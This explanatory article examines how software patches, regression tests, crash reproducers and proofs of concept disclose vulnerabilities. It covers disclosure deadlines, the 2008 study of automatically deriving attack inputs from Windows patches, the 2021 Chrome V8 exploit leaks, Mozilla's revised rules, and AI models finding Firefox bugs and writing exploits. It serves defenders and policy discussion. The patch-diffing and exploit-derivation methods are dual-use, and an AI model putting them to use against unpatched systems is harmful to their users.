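# How Tests, Proofs of Concept and Patches Reveal Ways to Attack Software

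## Patches, tests, reproducers and proofs of concept: what each one reveals

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading a private file or running code on someone else's computer. The program's maintainers remove the flaw with a patch, which is a change to the code. They want evidence that the flaw is real before they write the patch and that it is gone afterwards. This evidence may be the patch itself, a test that failed before the patch and passes after it, an input that crashed the old version, or code that demonstrates the flaw. All of these can be called "verification artifacts".

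An update takes time to reach everyone who runs the program. Until it does, the evidence that convinced the maintainer may also help someone attack machines that still run the old version.

Maintainers still have good reason to insist on evidence. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code of the Firefox browser, and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops it. According to Anthropic, the Firefox team trusted the reports because they came with minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and candidate patches. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says the test cases mattered because too many AI-assisted reports had been false alarms, and these let engineers reproduce each bug quickly. The engineers began putting fixes into the code within hours. The cURL project, which maintains a tool for transferring data, had fared worse.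 It ended its bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reports) in January 2026, which SC Media linked to a surge of AI-generated reports lacking detail or a proposed fix.

### A toy program with one missing check

Imagine a program that prints name badges. It reads a file of records, each of which starts with a number, the length of the name, followed by the name itself. The program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for the name (a byte holds one plain letter) and then copies in as many bytes as the number calls for. Its author forgot to check that the number is 16 or less, so a longer name spills over into neighbouring memory. The repair takes one line, marked here with a plus sign:

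```
  length = first number in the record
+ if length > 16: reject the record
  copy length bytes of the name into the 16-byte slot
```

A **patch diff** shows the difference between a program before and after a fix. Reviewers read diffs to check a change, and other developers read them to apply the change to their own copies. In an open-source project, anyone can read the diff as soon as a developer adds the fix to the public repository, where the project's code is stored online. If a company keeps its source code private, outsiders can still compare the old and new compiled programs. Comparing versions to work out which flaw a fix removes is called **patch diffing**. It can be done with source code or compiled code, but compiled code makes it harder.

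The badge diff shows where the flaw was and that the old code allowed a length over 16. It doesn't show how a bad record reaches that line, or whether an earlier part of the program already rejects long names. The answer is obvious in a program this small, but in a browser, finding the route can be much of the work. Even so, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero (2019), regards a public source patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if no one has labelled it a security fix.

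A **regression test** fails on the flawed version and passes on the repaired one, and developers keep it so that the bug does not return unnoticed. For the badge program, it might supply a record with a length of 40 and a forty-letter name, and check that the record is rejected. Tests normally sit in the same repository as the code, so the people who can read the patch can read them too. They give the reader a concrete input that the old version mishandles, already in the right format. How much that helps depends on how the developer wrote the test. A test that runs the whole program on a complete file shows how the input reaches the copying routine, but one that calls the routine directly does not.

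A **crash reproducer** is an input or short program that makes the flawed version crash. Many come from a **fuzzer**, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures. One common kind starts from valid stored inputs and changes them at random. Fuchsia, Google's operating-system project, calls these inputs seeds and the collection a corpus. The badge fuzzer might begin with a record for "Ann", alter it a few million times, and save the version whose first number became 200. Anyone who runs that file on the old program can see it crash without understanding why. The accompanying report gives part of the reason. According to the *Glossary* for ClusterFuzz, a Google system for running fuzzers at scale, the recorded details include a crash type, such as a particular kind of memory overflow, and a signature made from the chain of function calls at the moment of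 failure. Maintainers usually see the reproducer and the report before the public does.

Whether a **fuzzing seed** is harmless depends on its origin. The record for "Ann" reveals little beyond the file format. But if a project adds old crashing inputs to its seeds so that the fuzzer keeps revisiting them, those seeds are reproducers. Tests and reproducers also overlap in practice. The *Glossary* of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, recommends regression testing with the same small harness that is used to reproduce bug reports.

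A **proof of concept** (PoC), the broadest of these terms, is an input or program that shows someone can trigger a flaw, though not necessarily that an attacker would gain anything by it. A crash reproducer is a simple PoC. A fuller one for the badge program might be a short script that writes an oversized record and submits it as an ordinary user would, which shows that outsiders can reach the faulty line. The person who reports a bug generally sends the PoC privately with the report. Its audience may also include people who aren't programmers. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) describes operators who accept that an attack exists but need a working demonstration to persuade their managers that it is urgent, because an analysis cannot.

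### From a crash to an exploit

An **exploit** uses a flaw to gain something, such as running code or reading a protected file. The badge program's crash shows only that a long name overwrote whatever lay beside the 16-byte slot, which may have been unimportant. To turn the crash into an exploit, an attacker needs the overwritten memory to matter and needs control over what ends up there. Modern systems also shuffle the layout of memory each time a program starts, halt programs when they detect certain kinds of corruption, and confine risky programs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a hijacked program can do. An attack that gets past these defenses on one machine may still fail on another.

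Some crashes never become exploits. Many testers run programs with a memory sanitizer, a tool that deliberately stops a program at a memory error that might not otherwise crash it. So a 17-letter name could crash the test version of the badge program but print normally on a customer's machine. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated bug finding, distinguishes a "proof of vulnerability", which shows a violated security property in isolation, from a "proof of exploitability", which has to demonstrate a real capability, such as reading a file, against a realistically deployed system. According to the paper, a bug may allow only the first kind of proof because the test needs privileges that an attacker lacks, the system's defences block the attack, or the flaw exposes just a single byte.

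After finding the Firefox bugs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn them into exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, which worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. Turning bugs into exploits has since become easier. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June a stronger Anthropic model was producing exploits from Firefox patches within hours, though again in a test set-up and not the full browser. The paper's scoring is a useful way to distinguish a PoC from an exploit. A PoC counted if it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the program should never have been able to reach, and to do so only on the unpatched version.

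### Where the patch gap opens and closes

Artifacts become public at different stages of a fix. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, describes its process in *Life of a Security Issue*. A reporter first files the bug in a restricted queue, ideally with steps to reproduce it and a PoC. The security team confirms that the bug reproduces, rates its severity and assigns it to a developer. The developer writes a fix and a regression test and adds them to the public main branch, the shared code from which later releases are built. The description of the change need not hide that it fixes a security issue, but the developer may hold back the test if a snippet of JavaScript would easily trigger the bug. The team then decides whether to copy the fix into versions already in use. A release follows, with a short public note and a CVE number, which identifies the bug in the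 common catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An automated system normally opens the original report to everyone fourteen weeks after the developer marked the bug as fixed.

So an outsider can usually read the patch and the test before any ordinary user has the fixed browser, but has to wait about three months for the reporter's proof of concept.

The **patch gap** is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its reaching users. For Chromium, it opens when the fix enters the public repository. For a closed-source product, it opens on release day, when outsiders can first compare the compiled versions. It closes on each machine when the update is installed. Definitions vary, however. Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #32* defines the gap as ending when the fix ships in the stable version of the browser, while Project Zero's Tim Willis, in a July 2025 announcement,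 says it is usually defined as running from the release of a fix to its installation. Phone owners wait through both this delay and an earlier one that Willis calls the "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that build products around that component have not yet adopted it.

During this gap, the flaw is an **N-day** (or 1-day) vulnerability on every machine that lacks the update, meaning that it is publicly known or already patched but still present there. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about.

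Projects can be very slow to install patches. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) follows 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, a large collection of Java software libraries, into the projects that depend on them. For about 82% of the flaws whose dates the researchers could reconstruct, a repaired release existed before the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. But of the 1,677 cases in which they could date a project's move to the repaired release, 85.3% came after the database entry, by a median of 88 days. Those cases make up under 4% of the exposed pairs of flaw and project in the data, and they leave out every project that never updated. Security news seems to have had little to do with the timing, since only 7% of the sampled update requests mentioned the vulnerability. The median delay from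 release to adoption was 10 days where projects had set up automatic version updates and 111 days where the researchers found no sign of the update tool, though projects that automate updates may also be more careful in other ways.

It is hard to work out whether attackers used a given gap. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) collected public records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. The records included a dated patch for only 15.7% of them, and never included the date when somebody told the vendor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that one of their data collectors had been logging the publication of an exploit as an attack, which accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. A public PoC may make an attack easier, but it is not evidence that one took place.

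### Disclosure, deadlines and embargoes

The usual way to manage this information is **coordinated disclosure**, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, which has coordinated such reports since 1988, describes a loop in which people who know of a flaw keep asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. The finder can also choose how much to publish. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes full disclosure, which includes the PoC, from limited disclosure, which withholds the PoC or other technical details to slow attackers down while a fix goes out.

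Vendors customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details are published. Project Zero adopted this deadline after more than a decade in which vendors chose the date, many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed on time 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws subject to its deadline. From 2021 the team also waited 30 days after a timely patch to publish the details, so that users could update. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, details of a flaw patched on day 83 would be published on day 113.

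That rule ended on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish 90 days after the report in nearly all cases, whether or not the vulnerability had been fixed. The period is due to fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The extra 30 days had rested on the assumption that attackers need time to work out a vulnerability from its patch. Silvanovich argues that language models have made "zero patch-to-exploitation time" a reasonable, if imperfect, model of what attackers can do, so the wait gave users a false sense of secrecy. For now, the change shortens the time between patch and publication for some vendors and lengthens it for others. A vendor that patches on day 83 gets 7 days instead of 30, while one that patches on day 47 gets 43.

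Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. The main reason was that a bug one model can find will increasingly be found by others. Anthropic still waits after a patch before sharing full technical details, but it shortened that wait from 45 days to 30. The two organisations agree that knowledge of a bug no longer stays private for long, but their policies differ on whether to hold back details once the patch is out. Silvanovich's argument is strong for skilled attackers with a capable model, but weaker for people who would use a finished PoC and would not bother to derive one themselves.

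An **embargo** is an agreed period during which those who know of a flaw don't discuss it publicly. Maintainers use it to prepare a patch in private and to warn selected companies that will have to ship it. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, tells projects to set up private patch development and an embargo list. Each recipient added to the list brings some risk. Project Zero declines by default to share its reports with third parties because it has seen embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who gets in.

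### Three questions for every case

CERT/CC observes that disagreements about disclosure tend to centre on timing, the detail in a report and its audience. Those concerns, with the price of secrecy added, give three questions to put to any case:

- What did the artifact disclose, beyond what people could already see?
- To whom did it disclose this, and when?
- What would withholding it have cost?

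The last one is easy to neglect, because an attack makes news and a badly checked fix often does not. Fixes do fail. In January 2026, for instance, maintainers had to deal with a flaw in telnetd, an old remote-login program, that gave attackers full control without a password;

 four weeks later came a second flaw, which, as Shakevsky and colleagues note, exploited a weakness in the first one's patch. A developer who never receives a working reproducer cannot run the most direct check on a fix, which is to try the old attack again. Anthropic built that check into its own experiments with AI systems that write patches, alongside a run of the program's ordinary tests to make sure that nothing else had broken.

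If the badge program's author publishes the test's forty-letter record with the patch, everyone who reads the repository gets a working bad input, perhaps weeks before most users update. The author loses very little by keeping the record private for those weeks, having already run the test. A company that ships its own modified copy of the program loses more, because it has to build its own bad record before it can tell whether the fix works there.

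## Deriving attack inputs from Windows updates: the 2008 study

Suppose the badge program's author keeps the forty-letter test private and publishes only the repaired program, in compiled form. Microsoft distributes Windows fixes in roughly this way, and reverse engineers had learned to work backwards from them to the flaws well before 2008. In a mailing-list message titled *Microsoft silently fixes security vulnerabilities*, Pusscat (2006) put the usual time from a Microsoft patch to a proof of concept at under two hours. In Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a developer of intrusion-detection software recalled doing similar work for defence. The people who found the flaw behind Blaster, a worm that spread between Windows machines, had refused to publish any details, so the developer compared the old and new Windows files to find out what attacks to look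 for.

People who worked out attacks from patches had tools for comparing files but did most of the rest by hand. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) asked whether software could derive an attack input from a patch automatically. The four researchers, from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Pittsburgh, built a tool that used formal logic and tried it on five Microsoft programs. This was long before people used language models for the same task on Windows patches.

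### The problem and the central idea

The researchers call the unpatched program P and the patched one P′. They also assume a safety policy, written φ, which is a test that a monitor applies to the program's memory and variables at each step as it runs. For the badge program, the policy might be that nothing may write past the end of the 16-byte slot. The task is to find an input x for which

φ(P(x)) = unsafe, but φ(P′(x)) = safe.

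The input x makes the old version break the policy, but not the new one. A badge record with a forty-letter name is one such input, and the input in a typical regression test for a memory flaw would be another. The tool was therefore meant to reconstruct, from compiled code alone, something very close to the test that the author kept back.

Brumley and colleagues call any such x an "exploit", regardless of what an attacker could do with it. Even an input that only crashes P counts, although it would usually be called just a proof of concept. Much of the argument that followed was about this use of the word.

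Many flaws exist because a program accepts inputs it should reject, and developers usually fix them by adding a check. The new check in the update shows where P goes wrong and under what condition. An input that reaches the check and fails it is a good candidate for attacking P.

The researchers used an existing comparison tool to list the new checks. Their own software then worked out the logical conditions an input must meet to reach a given check and fail it, and passed them to a solver, a program that searches for values that meet such conditions. For the badge program, the record must be well formed enough to reach the copying line and have a length above 16.

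The result is only a candidate because comparison tools also report changes that don't affect what the program does. A compiler may write an old check in a new but equivalent form, and both versions will then treat an input that fails the check the same way. So the last step was to run the candidate on P to see whether it broke the policy.

This method works only when the fix adds a new check. If the badge author had enlarged the slot to 64 bytes instead, there would have been no new check to fail, and the researchers excluded such fixes from their scope. They also acknowledge that the tool could miss a flaw if an input had to fail two new checks together, because the tool considered each check separately.

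### Five Windows updates

Microsoft had already patched all five flaws. For the ASP.NET, IGMP and PNG flaws, the researchers knew of no public exploit.

| Component | What it does | Seconds to an input | What the input did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA_SetItem | Manages memory; web pages could reach it through Internet Explorer | 378 | Crashed the browser |
| ASP.NET filter | Keeps visitors out of private folders on a web server | 28 | Read files in those folders |
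| GDI | Draws graphics on the screen | 119 | Caused a denial of service |
| IGMP | Handles network messages about group membership | 186 | Froze the whole machine |
| PNG | Reads image files | 131 | Crashed the program |

The times include comparing the two versions and are for the fastest variant of the tool on each flaw. The IGMP and PNG totals are sums of figures the paper gives separately. The comparison took most of the time for every flaw except the PNG one. For DSA_SetItem, it took 372 of the 378 seconds, and finding the input took less than six.

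These totals slightly overstate the tool's performance. They cover only the check that turned out to matter, and for DSA_SetItem the tool would have tried two others first. Each of the fastest runs also began with a recording of the program handling an ordinary input that the researchers had to supply, such as a valid web page or a logged web request. A poor choice of input could make the attempt fail. For IGMP and PNG, no input that followed the recorded route could fail the new check, and an analysis of all the routes at once ran out of memory. The tool succeeded on those two only by following the recording up to the faulty routine and then considering many routes within that routine.

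A monitor confirmed the results for the three memory flaws, in DSA_SetItem, GDI and PNG. It could not recognise a frozen machine or a wrongly opened folder, so the researchers checked those two by hand. They also report taking control of a program through each memory flaw, but this was much less automatic. They had to launch the attack repeatedly until the program's changing memory layout happened to match.

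### Early and late recipients

From these results the researchers argued that the way Microsoft distributed updates was itself unsafe. The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who receives a patch can work out an attack on the unpatched program.
2. Doing so can take minutes.
3. Computers receive a patch over many hours or days, because vendors stagger downloads to avoid overloading their servers.
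4. Once an exploit exists, it can reach most vulnerable machines within minutes, as the Slammer worm had shown.

The first recipients could therefore attack most of the others before those others had a chance to download the fix. Five successes don't show that the first two premises hold for patches in general, and the researchers say that their techniques may not always work. They argue that defenders should still estimate an attacker's abilities conservatively, and so should treat anyone with the patch as "armed with an exploit".

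The evidence for the third premise came from *Planet Scale Software Updates*, a 2006 Microsoft Research study of the Windows update service by Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues. Brumley and colleagues cite its finding that 80% of internet addresses took about 24 hours to check for a new patch. The figure counts addresses that contacted the service, not computers that installed anything. It is a share of the addresses seen over three days in January 2006, so a machine that stayed off throughout is left out. Microsoft released the security patch in that data on the second day, so the first-day figure describes how often computers check in, whether or not there is a patch to collect.

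The premise still holds, though, because the delay was part of the design. Gkantsidis and colleagues explain that Windows computers checked for updates automatically at random intervals of 18 to 22 hours. On those figures, only about one always-on computer in 400 would have checked within three minutes of a release, but all of them would have checked within 22 hours. (Always-on computers made up about a fifth of the total. Others checked soon after their owners switched them on.) The second premise therefore matters a great deal, because an attacker who needs three minutes can target almost every machine, but by the time one who needs a full day is ready, every computer left on has at least been offered the fix.

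### Was it really an exploit?

The second premise is the one that critics attacked. A summary that the blog Schneier on Security's *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches* (2008) reproduced, apparently in the researchers' own words, promised "a working exploit within seconds". According to Errata Security, a firm that reverse-engineered patches a couple of times a month, the paper had shown no such thing. Its post divides the job into five steps:

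- find what changed;
- find values that make the changed code misbehave;
- get those values to the code from outside, in a network message or a file;
- turn the misbehaviour into control of the program;
- adapt the result to different versions of the target.

According to this account, the tool automates only the second step, which rarely takes a person more than a couple of minutes. The third step is usually the hardest, and the fourth can take days.

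The reverse engineer Halvar Flake made a similar objection the same day in *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008), on the blog addxorrol. Flake thought the work impressive but refused to call a crash a "compromise", and added that the tool had succeeded only on extremely simple flaws. A patch may show that some value must not exceed a limit, but the tool had no way to arrange the events that led to that value if the program calculated it from a long series of them.

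The objection is right about the three memory flaws, where the tool itself produced a crash and the researchers needed repeated launches to get further. It is too strong for the other two. Reading files in a protected folder is what an attacker would want from the ASP.NET flaw, and freezing a machine over the network does damage without further work. The tool also did some of Errata Security's third step, since a recording that starts from a real web request already shows a way in from outside. But when the patched code was a library, a component that other programs call, the tool might produce only a set of values for one of the library's functions, with no route to that function from outside. Brumley and colleagues had found that 84% of Microsoft's security updates in 2006 changed libraries.

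This means the policy conclusion can't rest on exploits taking minutes for most memory flaws, but early recipients of a patch still get a head start. Errata Security itself thought that someone would probably have a working exploit within 24 hours of a patch for a major flaw. CRN's *Hackers Develop Automated Exploits*, a trade-press report on the study, put the usual time at one to three days. At that pace, delivering a patch to everybody in the same hour would protect fewer machines than the study implied, because most machines that updated automatically would have been offered the patch before an exploit existed. It was clear without the new tool that machines whose owners waited a week were in danger, whether exploits took minutes or days.

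Black-market prices provided some evidence that hours mattered to criminals. In a post that shares the study's title, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Ollmann (2008) reported that prices were rising for exploits released within hours of a patch and were very low for those released a day or two later. Ollmann still doubted that automation would change much, since the skilled people who could build a reliable tool could already write exploits fast enough to satisfy their employers.

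*Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016) charts flaws in Microsoft products that let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. In every year from 2006 to 2015, Microsoft knew of attacks within 30 days of the patch for only a minority of these flaws. These figures don't suggest that quick exploitation became the norm, but they can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

Even so, it can make sense to plan for an attacker more capable than any yet seen if the precautions have few drawbacks, but all three that the researchers considered had drawbacks.

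### Obfuscation, encryption and faster delivery

The vendor could disguise the change by altering the compiled program in thousands of irrelevant places, so that the new check is hard to find. The researchers thought this would be the easiest way to defeat their own tool, and techniques for it were widely available. But they also recognized that a better comparison tool might still find the change under a simple disguise, that it would be hard to know how much disguise was enough, and that users would not accept slower programs. Flake added that Microsoft would struggle to debug its own software and that users could no longer inspect a patch to make sure it was not malicious. Worse, attackers who learned to undo the disguise would have no reason to tell anyone, so Microsoft might keep relying on it long after it had stopped working.

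In *Protecting your software updates* (2013), Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere generated deliberately varied compiled versions of four patched programs and ran popular comparison tools on them. The variation made the tools far less effective, but it also made the programs 20% to 60% slower on average. Even at the milder of two settings, a 4-kilobyte patch for the compression program bzip2 grew to about 200 kilobytes. The researchers aimed only to delay attackers and raise their costs, because they considered full technical protection impossible.

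Encryption would leave the program unchanged. The vendor would send out the patch encrypted, wait until most computers had it, and then broadcast a short key that unlocks it everywhere at almost the same time. Until then, nobody could learn about the flaw from the patch. But everyone would have to wait for a fix that already exists. That delay is hard to justify if a few attackers already know of the flaw, and the researchers left open whether vendors should encrypt patches in such cases. They also expected some users to dislike having a patch they could not apply, and had no solution for computers that were offline when the key went out.

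The scheme also assumes that downloading is the main delay in patching. Bambenek (2008), in *Defenses Against Automated Patch-Based Exploit Generation*, argued that the main delay was restarting. Most Windows patches took effect only after a reboot, which businesses postponed until night or a scheduled maintenance period. A computer could have both the patch and the key but still be running the flawed program while an attacker with the same key was already comparing the files.

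The last proposal was to deliver patches faster. Gkantsidis and colleagues had suggested letting computers pass updates to one another, mainly to reduce the load on Microsoft's servers, and Brumley and colleagues thought that such a network might also shorten the wait. It would still miss machines that were switched off, and they were not sure it would be fast enough to protect against an attacker who needed only minutes. Flake dismissed the other two proposals but did not object to this one. Bambenek wanted vendors to go further and design as many patches as possible to work without a reboot. For patches that still required one, administrators would need temporary workarounds, such as a setting they could change on every machine from one place, to protect the flawed program until they could restart it.

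## Regression tests for browser bugs: the Chrome leaks of 2021 and Mozilla's changing rules

Outsiders could not study a Microsoft fix until release day, but Chrome and Firefox developers work in public, so anyone may be able to read a fix and its regression test days or weeks before ordinary users get the update. The test may be a short piece of JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs. A malicious page would use JavaScript too, so a browser test can give an attacker a better start than the badge program's forty-letter record would.

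Browser developers have disagreed about whether to delay publishing these tests. Mozilla used to delay the test for every security fix to a released version of Firefox, and now leaves the decision to the developer. Chromium's written rules at first included no delay and later allowed one in a few cases. The best-known leaks involved V8, the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript. Microsoft Edge, Opera, Brave and other browsers also use V8, so a published fix can reveal a flaw that remains in each browser until it ships an update.

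### Exodus Intelligence's warnings in 2019

In April 2019, István Kurucsai of the security firm Exodus Intelligence published exploit code for a flaw that V8's developers had already fixed. The fix had not yet reached Chrome 73, then the stable version, which an estimated one billion or more people were using. Kurucsai wanted to expose that delay, according to the news report *Researcher publishes Google Chrome exploit*. Exodus published similar research in September. Its researchers had read through V8's change log, picked out the security fixes and written exploits for them, according to The Record's *Security researcher drops Chrome and Edge exploit on Twitter*.

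Chrome's security team was measuring the same delay. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* put the median patch gap at about 33 days for Chrome 76. New versions came out every six weeks, so a fix could wait a long time for the next one. The team began copying more fixes into the version already in use and added a security release halfway through each cycle, which cut the median to about 19 days for Chrome 77. With a release every two weeks, the median fell to 15 days for Chrome 78.

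The Record says Google cut the gap from 33 days to 15 in February 2020 in response to Exodus, but the team's own figures show that it had already fallen to 15 days by the last quarter of 2019. Fifteen days is still a long time if a skilled person can write an exploit in two or three, and half of the fixes took longer than 15.

### Two exploits in three days

At the Pwn2Own hacking contest, held from 6 to 8 April 2021, Bruno Keith and Niklas Baumstark of Dataflow Security won $100,000 by using a V8 flaw to run their own code inside Chrome and Edge. Under the contest's rules, the details went privately to Chrome's security team so it could prepare a fix.

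Kaspersky (2021), a security company that was investigating attacks on its customers that month, reconstructed what happened next. On 12 April, V8's developers published fixes for the contest flaw and a related one in the public repository. Each fix came with a regression test, a JavaScript file that triggered the flaw. Later that day, Rajvardhan Agarwal, a security researcher in India, published a working exploit for the contest flaw. The next day, Google released an update to fix the flaw.

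Chrome 90 followed on 14 April with 37 security fixes, but not the fix for the companion flaw. The same day, someone using the name "frust" published an exploit for that flaw that worked on Chrome 90. Chrome users got the fix six days later.

| | Contest flaw | Companion flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and test become public | 12 April | 12 April |
| Exploit published | 12 April | 14 April |
| Chrome update with the fix | 13 April | 20 April |

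Both gaps were shorter than the 15-day median that Google had worked to reach. But Agarwal may have had more time than the table suggests. The Record reported on 12 April that the developers had patched the contest flaw the week before, and its *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online* (2021) described Agarwal as working over the weekend. If so, the exploit took days, not hours. Either way, it was public before the update.

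Neither exploit could take over an ordinary installation of Chrome by itself. Both ran their code inside the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to get out. Kaspersky notes that Agarwal's exploit was meant for a browser with the sandbox switched off, and three researchers who examined frust's code for The Record found that it could not escape the sandbox either. But Agarwal pointed out that programs with Chromium built in, and servers that run it without a visible window, often have no sandbox, so the published code was a much more complete attack against them.

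### How much did the tests help?

Baumstark was unhappy to see the contest flaw made public so soon. The Hacker News (2021) quotes a tweet doubting that it was "too smart of Google to add that regression test right away".

The complaint is reasonable, but it's hard to tell how much the test contributed. Agarwal told The Record that the work started from the patches in V8's source code, and Exodus had shown two years earlier that a skilled researcher could work from V8 fixes. The contest's organiser had also announced that a team had broken into Chrome with a particular type of flaw, so anyone reading the changes knew roughly what to look for and that it could be exploited. The test provided an input that reached the flaw, which could have saved Agarwal some work, but the patch and the announcement would still have been available without it.

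The companion flaw matters more because criminals or spies may have used it. On 14 and 15 April, Kaspersky detected targeted attacks on several companies, all through Chrome. It could not recover the part of the attack that broke into the browser, so it used the dates to infer which flaw was involved. It ruled out the contest flaw because some victims had already installed the 13 April update, which fixed that flaw but left the companion flaw open. Kaspersky suspected that the attackers had used the companion flaw's regression test to develop their exploit, or had acquired the exploit from someone else.

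This is the closest thing to a documented attack built on a browser's regression test, but the evidence is circumstantial. The attackers could have worked from the patch alone. They could also have adapted frust's exploit, but they would have had to move very quickly, because it came out the day Kaspersky first saw attacks.

They did have a way out of the sandbox, through flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not patch until 8 June. The sandbox, which made the published exploits look fairly safe, therefore didn't protect everyone. A group that already has a sandbox escape needs only a way to exploit the browser itself, which a V8 patch and its test may help it find.

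### Mozilla's four-week rule

Mozilla had long barred developers from publishing a test with the fix. An older version of its *Security/Bug Approval Process* gives the reason: "Remember we don't want to 0-day ourselves!" Developers had to keep the test out of the repository until a Firefox release with the fix had been available for at least four weeks. The rule exempted flaws that had never reached a released version, because ordinary users had never been exposed to them.

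Developers were also not to mention in code comments that a change fixed a security issue, and they were to avoid linking the private bug report to public ones that might hint at the problem. They could give a full explanation after users had the update.

Fixes for most serious flaws also needed the security team's approval before they went into the repository. On the request form, which Mozilla still uses, developers must say how easily someone could deduce the flaw from the patch, and whether comments or tests "paint a bulls-eye on the security problem". The approver can tell the developer to save the test for later, bundle the fix with another change, or wait until closer to the release. Waiting shortens the patch gap because the fix becomes public later. If it enters the repository two days before a release, outsiders have only those two days to study it before the release, but developers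 also have less time to find out whether it breaks something.

These precautions depended on attackers failing to notice a fix or taking a long time to understand it. The four-week wait for tests also protected people who had been offered the update but hadn't installed it.

### The 2026 revision

Mozilla now thinks that disguising a patch achieves little. According to its current rules, the *Security Bug Approval Process*, disguise once frustrated attackers, but AI tools can now analyse most fixes on their own and work out both the cause of the flaw and how to trigger it. In many cases they can also produce a proof of concept that shows an attacker could gain control. Mozilla therefore relies mainly on shipping fixes as fast as possible, and has cut back the approval process so that it doesn't slow developers down. Its claim about AI fits the experiments by Xiao and colleagues on Firefox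 patches, although those did not attack the full browser.

Developers need approval only when a flaw in Firefox's parent process can be triggered from a content process. Content processes handle web pages and have limited access to the computer. The parent process runs the whole browser and has much more access, so such a flaw lets an attacker escape the sandbox. Developers no longer need approval for a serious flaw that affects only a content process, or for one that lets an attacker move from one restricted process to another. They don't need it even for a flaw in the parent process if a recent change introduced the flaw and it has appeared only in Nightly, the daily test version of Firefox.

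Mozilla says the change is meant to protect the worst vulnerabilities while reducing the burden on developers. Without a sandbox escape, the V8 exploits could do little to an ordinary Chrome user, which suggests why escapes deserve the extra care. The old approvals may also have added little in many cases, since Mozilla describes the most common decision as "land whenever", for fixes that are unlikely to break anything and flaws that are fairly hard to exploit.

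Mozilla no longer requires developers to delay every test. Its *Fixing Security Bugs* explains that, because of AI tools, separating the test from the patch is often not worth the effort. Developers should still consider separating them when the flaw is unusually hard to work out from the patch or to trigger. The test should then wait until the fixed release has been out for at least four weeks, as before.

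Mozilla did not date the change. The instructions include a sample reminder for a developer to add a delayed test on 30 November 2026, so the current wording was probably written that year. Four weeks was the length of one Firefox release cycle until September 2026, and is now the length of two.

The effort Mozilla wants to save is mostly bookkeeping. A developer who holds back a test has to put it in a separate change and remember to add it later, either by opening a second private bug or by setting an automated reminder for weeks later. If the developer forgets, Firefox never gets the test. Until the test is added, the project's ordinary automated checks can't use it to catch a later change that reintroduces the flaw.

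The new exception makes sense because it depends on what the test adds. Publishing the test adds little risk for users if anyone with a good model can get from the patch to a triggering input in an hour, but it may save an attacker weeks if the route to the faulty code is long and obscure. Developers have to judge this when they already know how to trigger the bug, and someone who has just spent three days on a flaw may well think that the patch makes it obvious.

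Mozilla still disguises security fixes to some extent, despite what it says about AI. Commit messages, the short descriptions that go with each change, must not mention security, and detailed explanations belong in the private bug report. Firefox developers can test changes on shared machines called Try servers, whose contents anyone can view. Mozilla asks them to avoid sending security fixes there if possible, and otherwise suggests mixing the fix with unrelated work or presenting it as something else, such as a performance improvement. Mozilla also tells them not to send the test case that demonstrates the vulnerability, even though they may soon add a test to the main repository.

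Neutral commit messages are defensible because they take no extra time to write, and an attacker with limited computing time still has to choose which of many changes to examine. Disguising a security fix as a performance improvement is harder to reconcile with the new policy. It can mislead reviewers and later maintainers, and a model that reads the code may soon identify the fix anyway.

Mozilla now asks developers not to discuss general patterns of faulty code in bug reports filed by outsiders, or in any bug report if fixing the pattern is likely to take half a year or more. They should move the discussion to a separate bug report, because AI is good at using a description of a pattern to find new bugs that match it. A clear explanation of a fixed flaw can therefore help a reader find similar flaws that nobody has fixed.

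### Chromium's rules before and after

In the earlier version of *Life of a Security Issue*, Chromium told developers to write a fix and a regression test and to give the bug's number in the description. It did not tell them to disguise the fix or delay the test. In the revised version, Chromium asks for as complete a description as possible, with no need for disguise, and adds the exception for tests of flaws that JavaScript can easily trigger.

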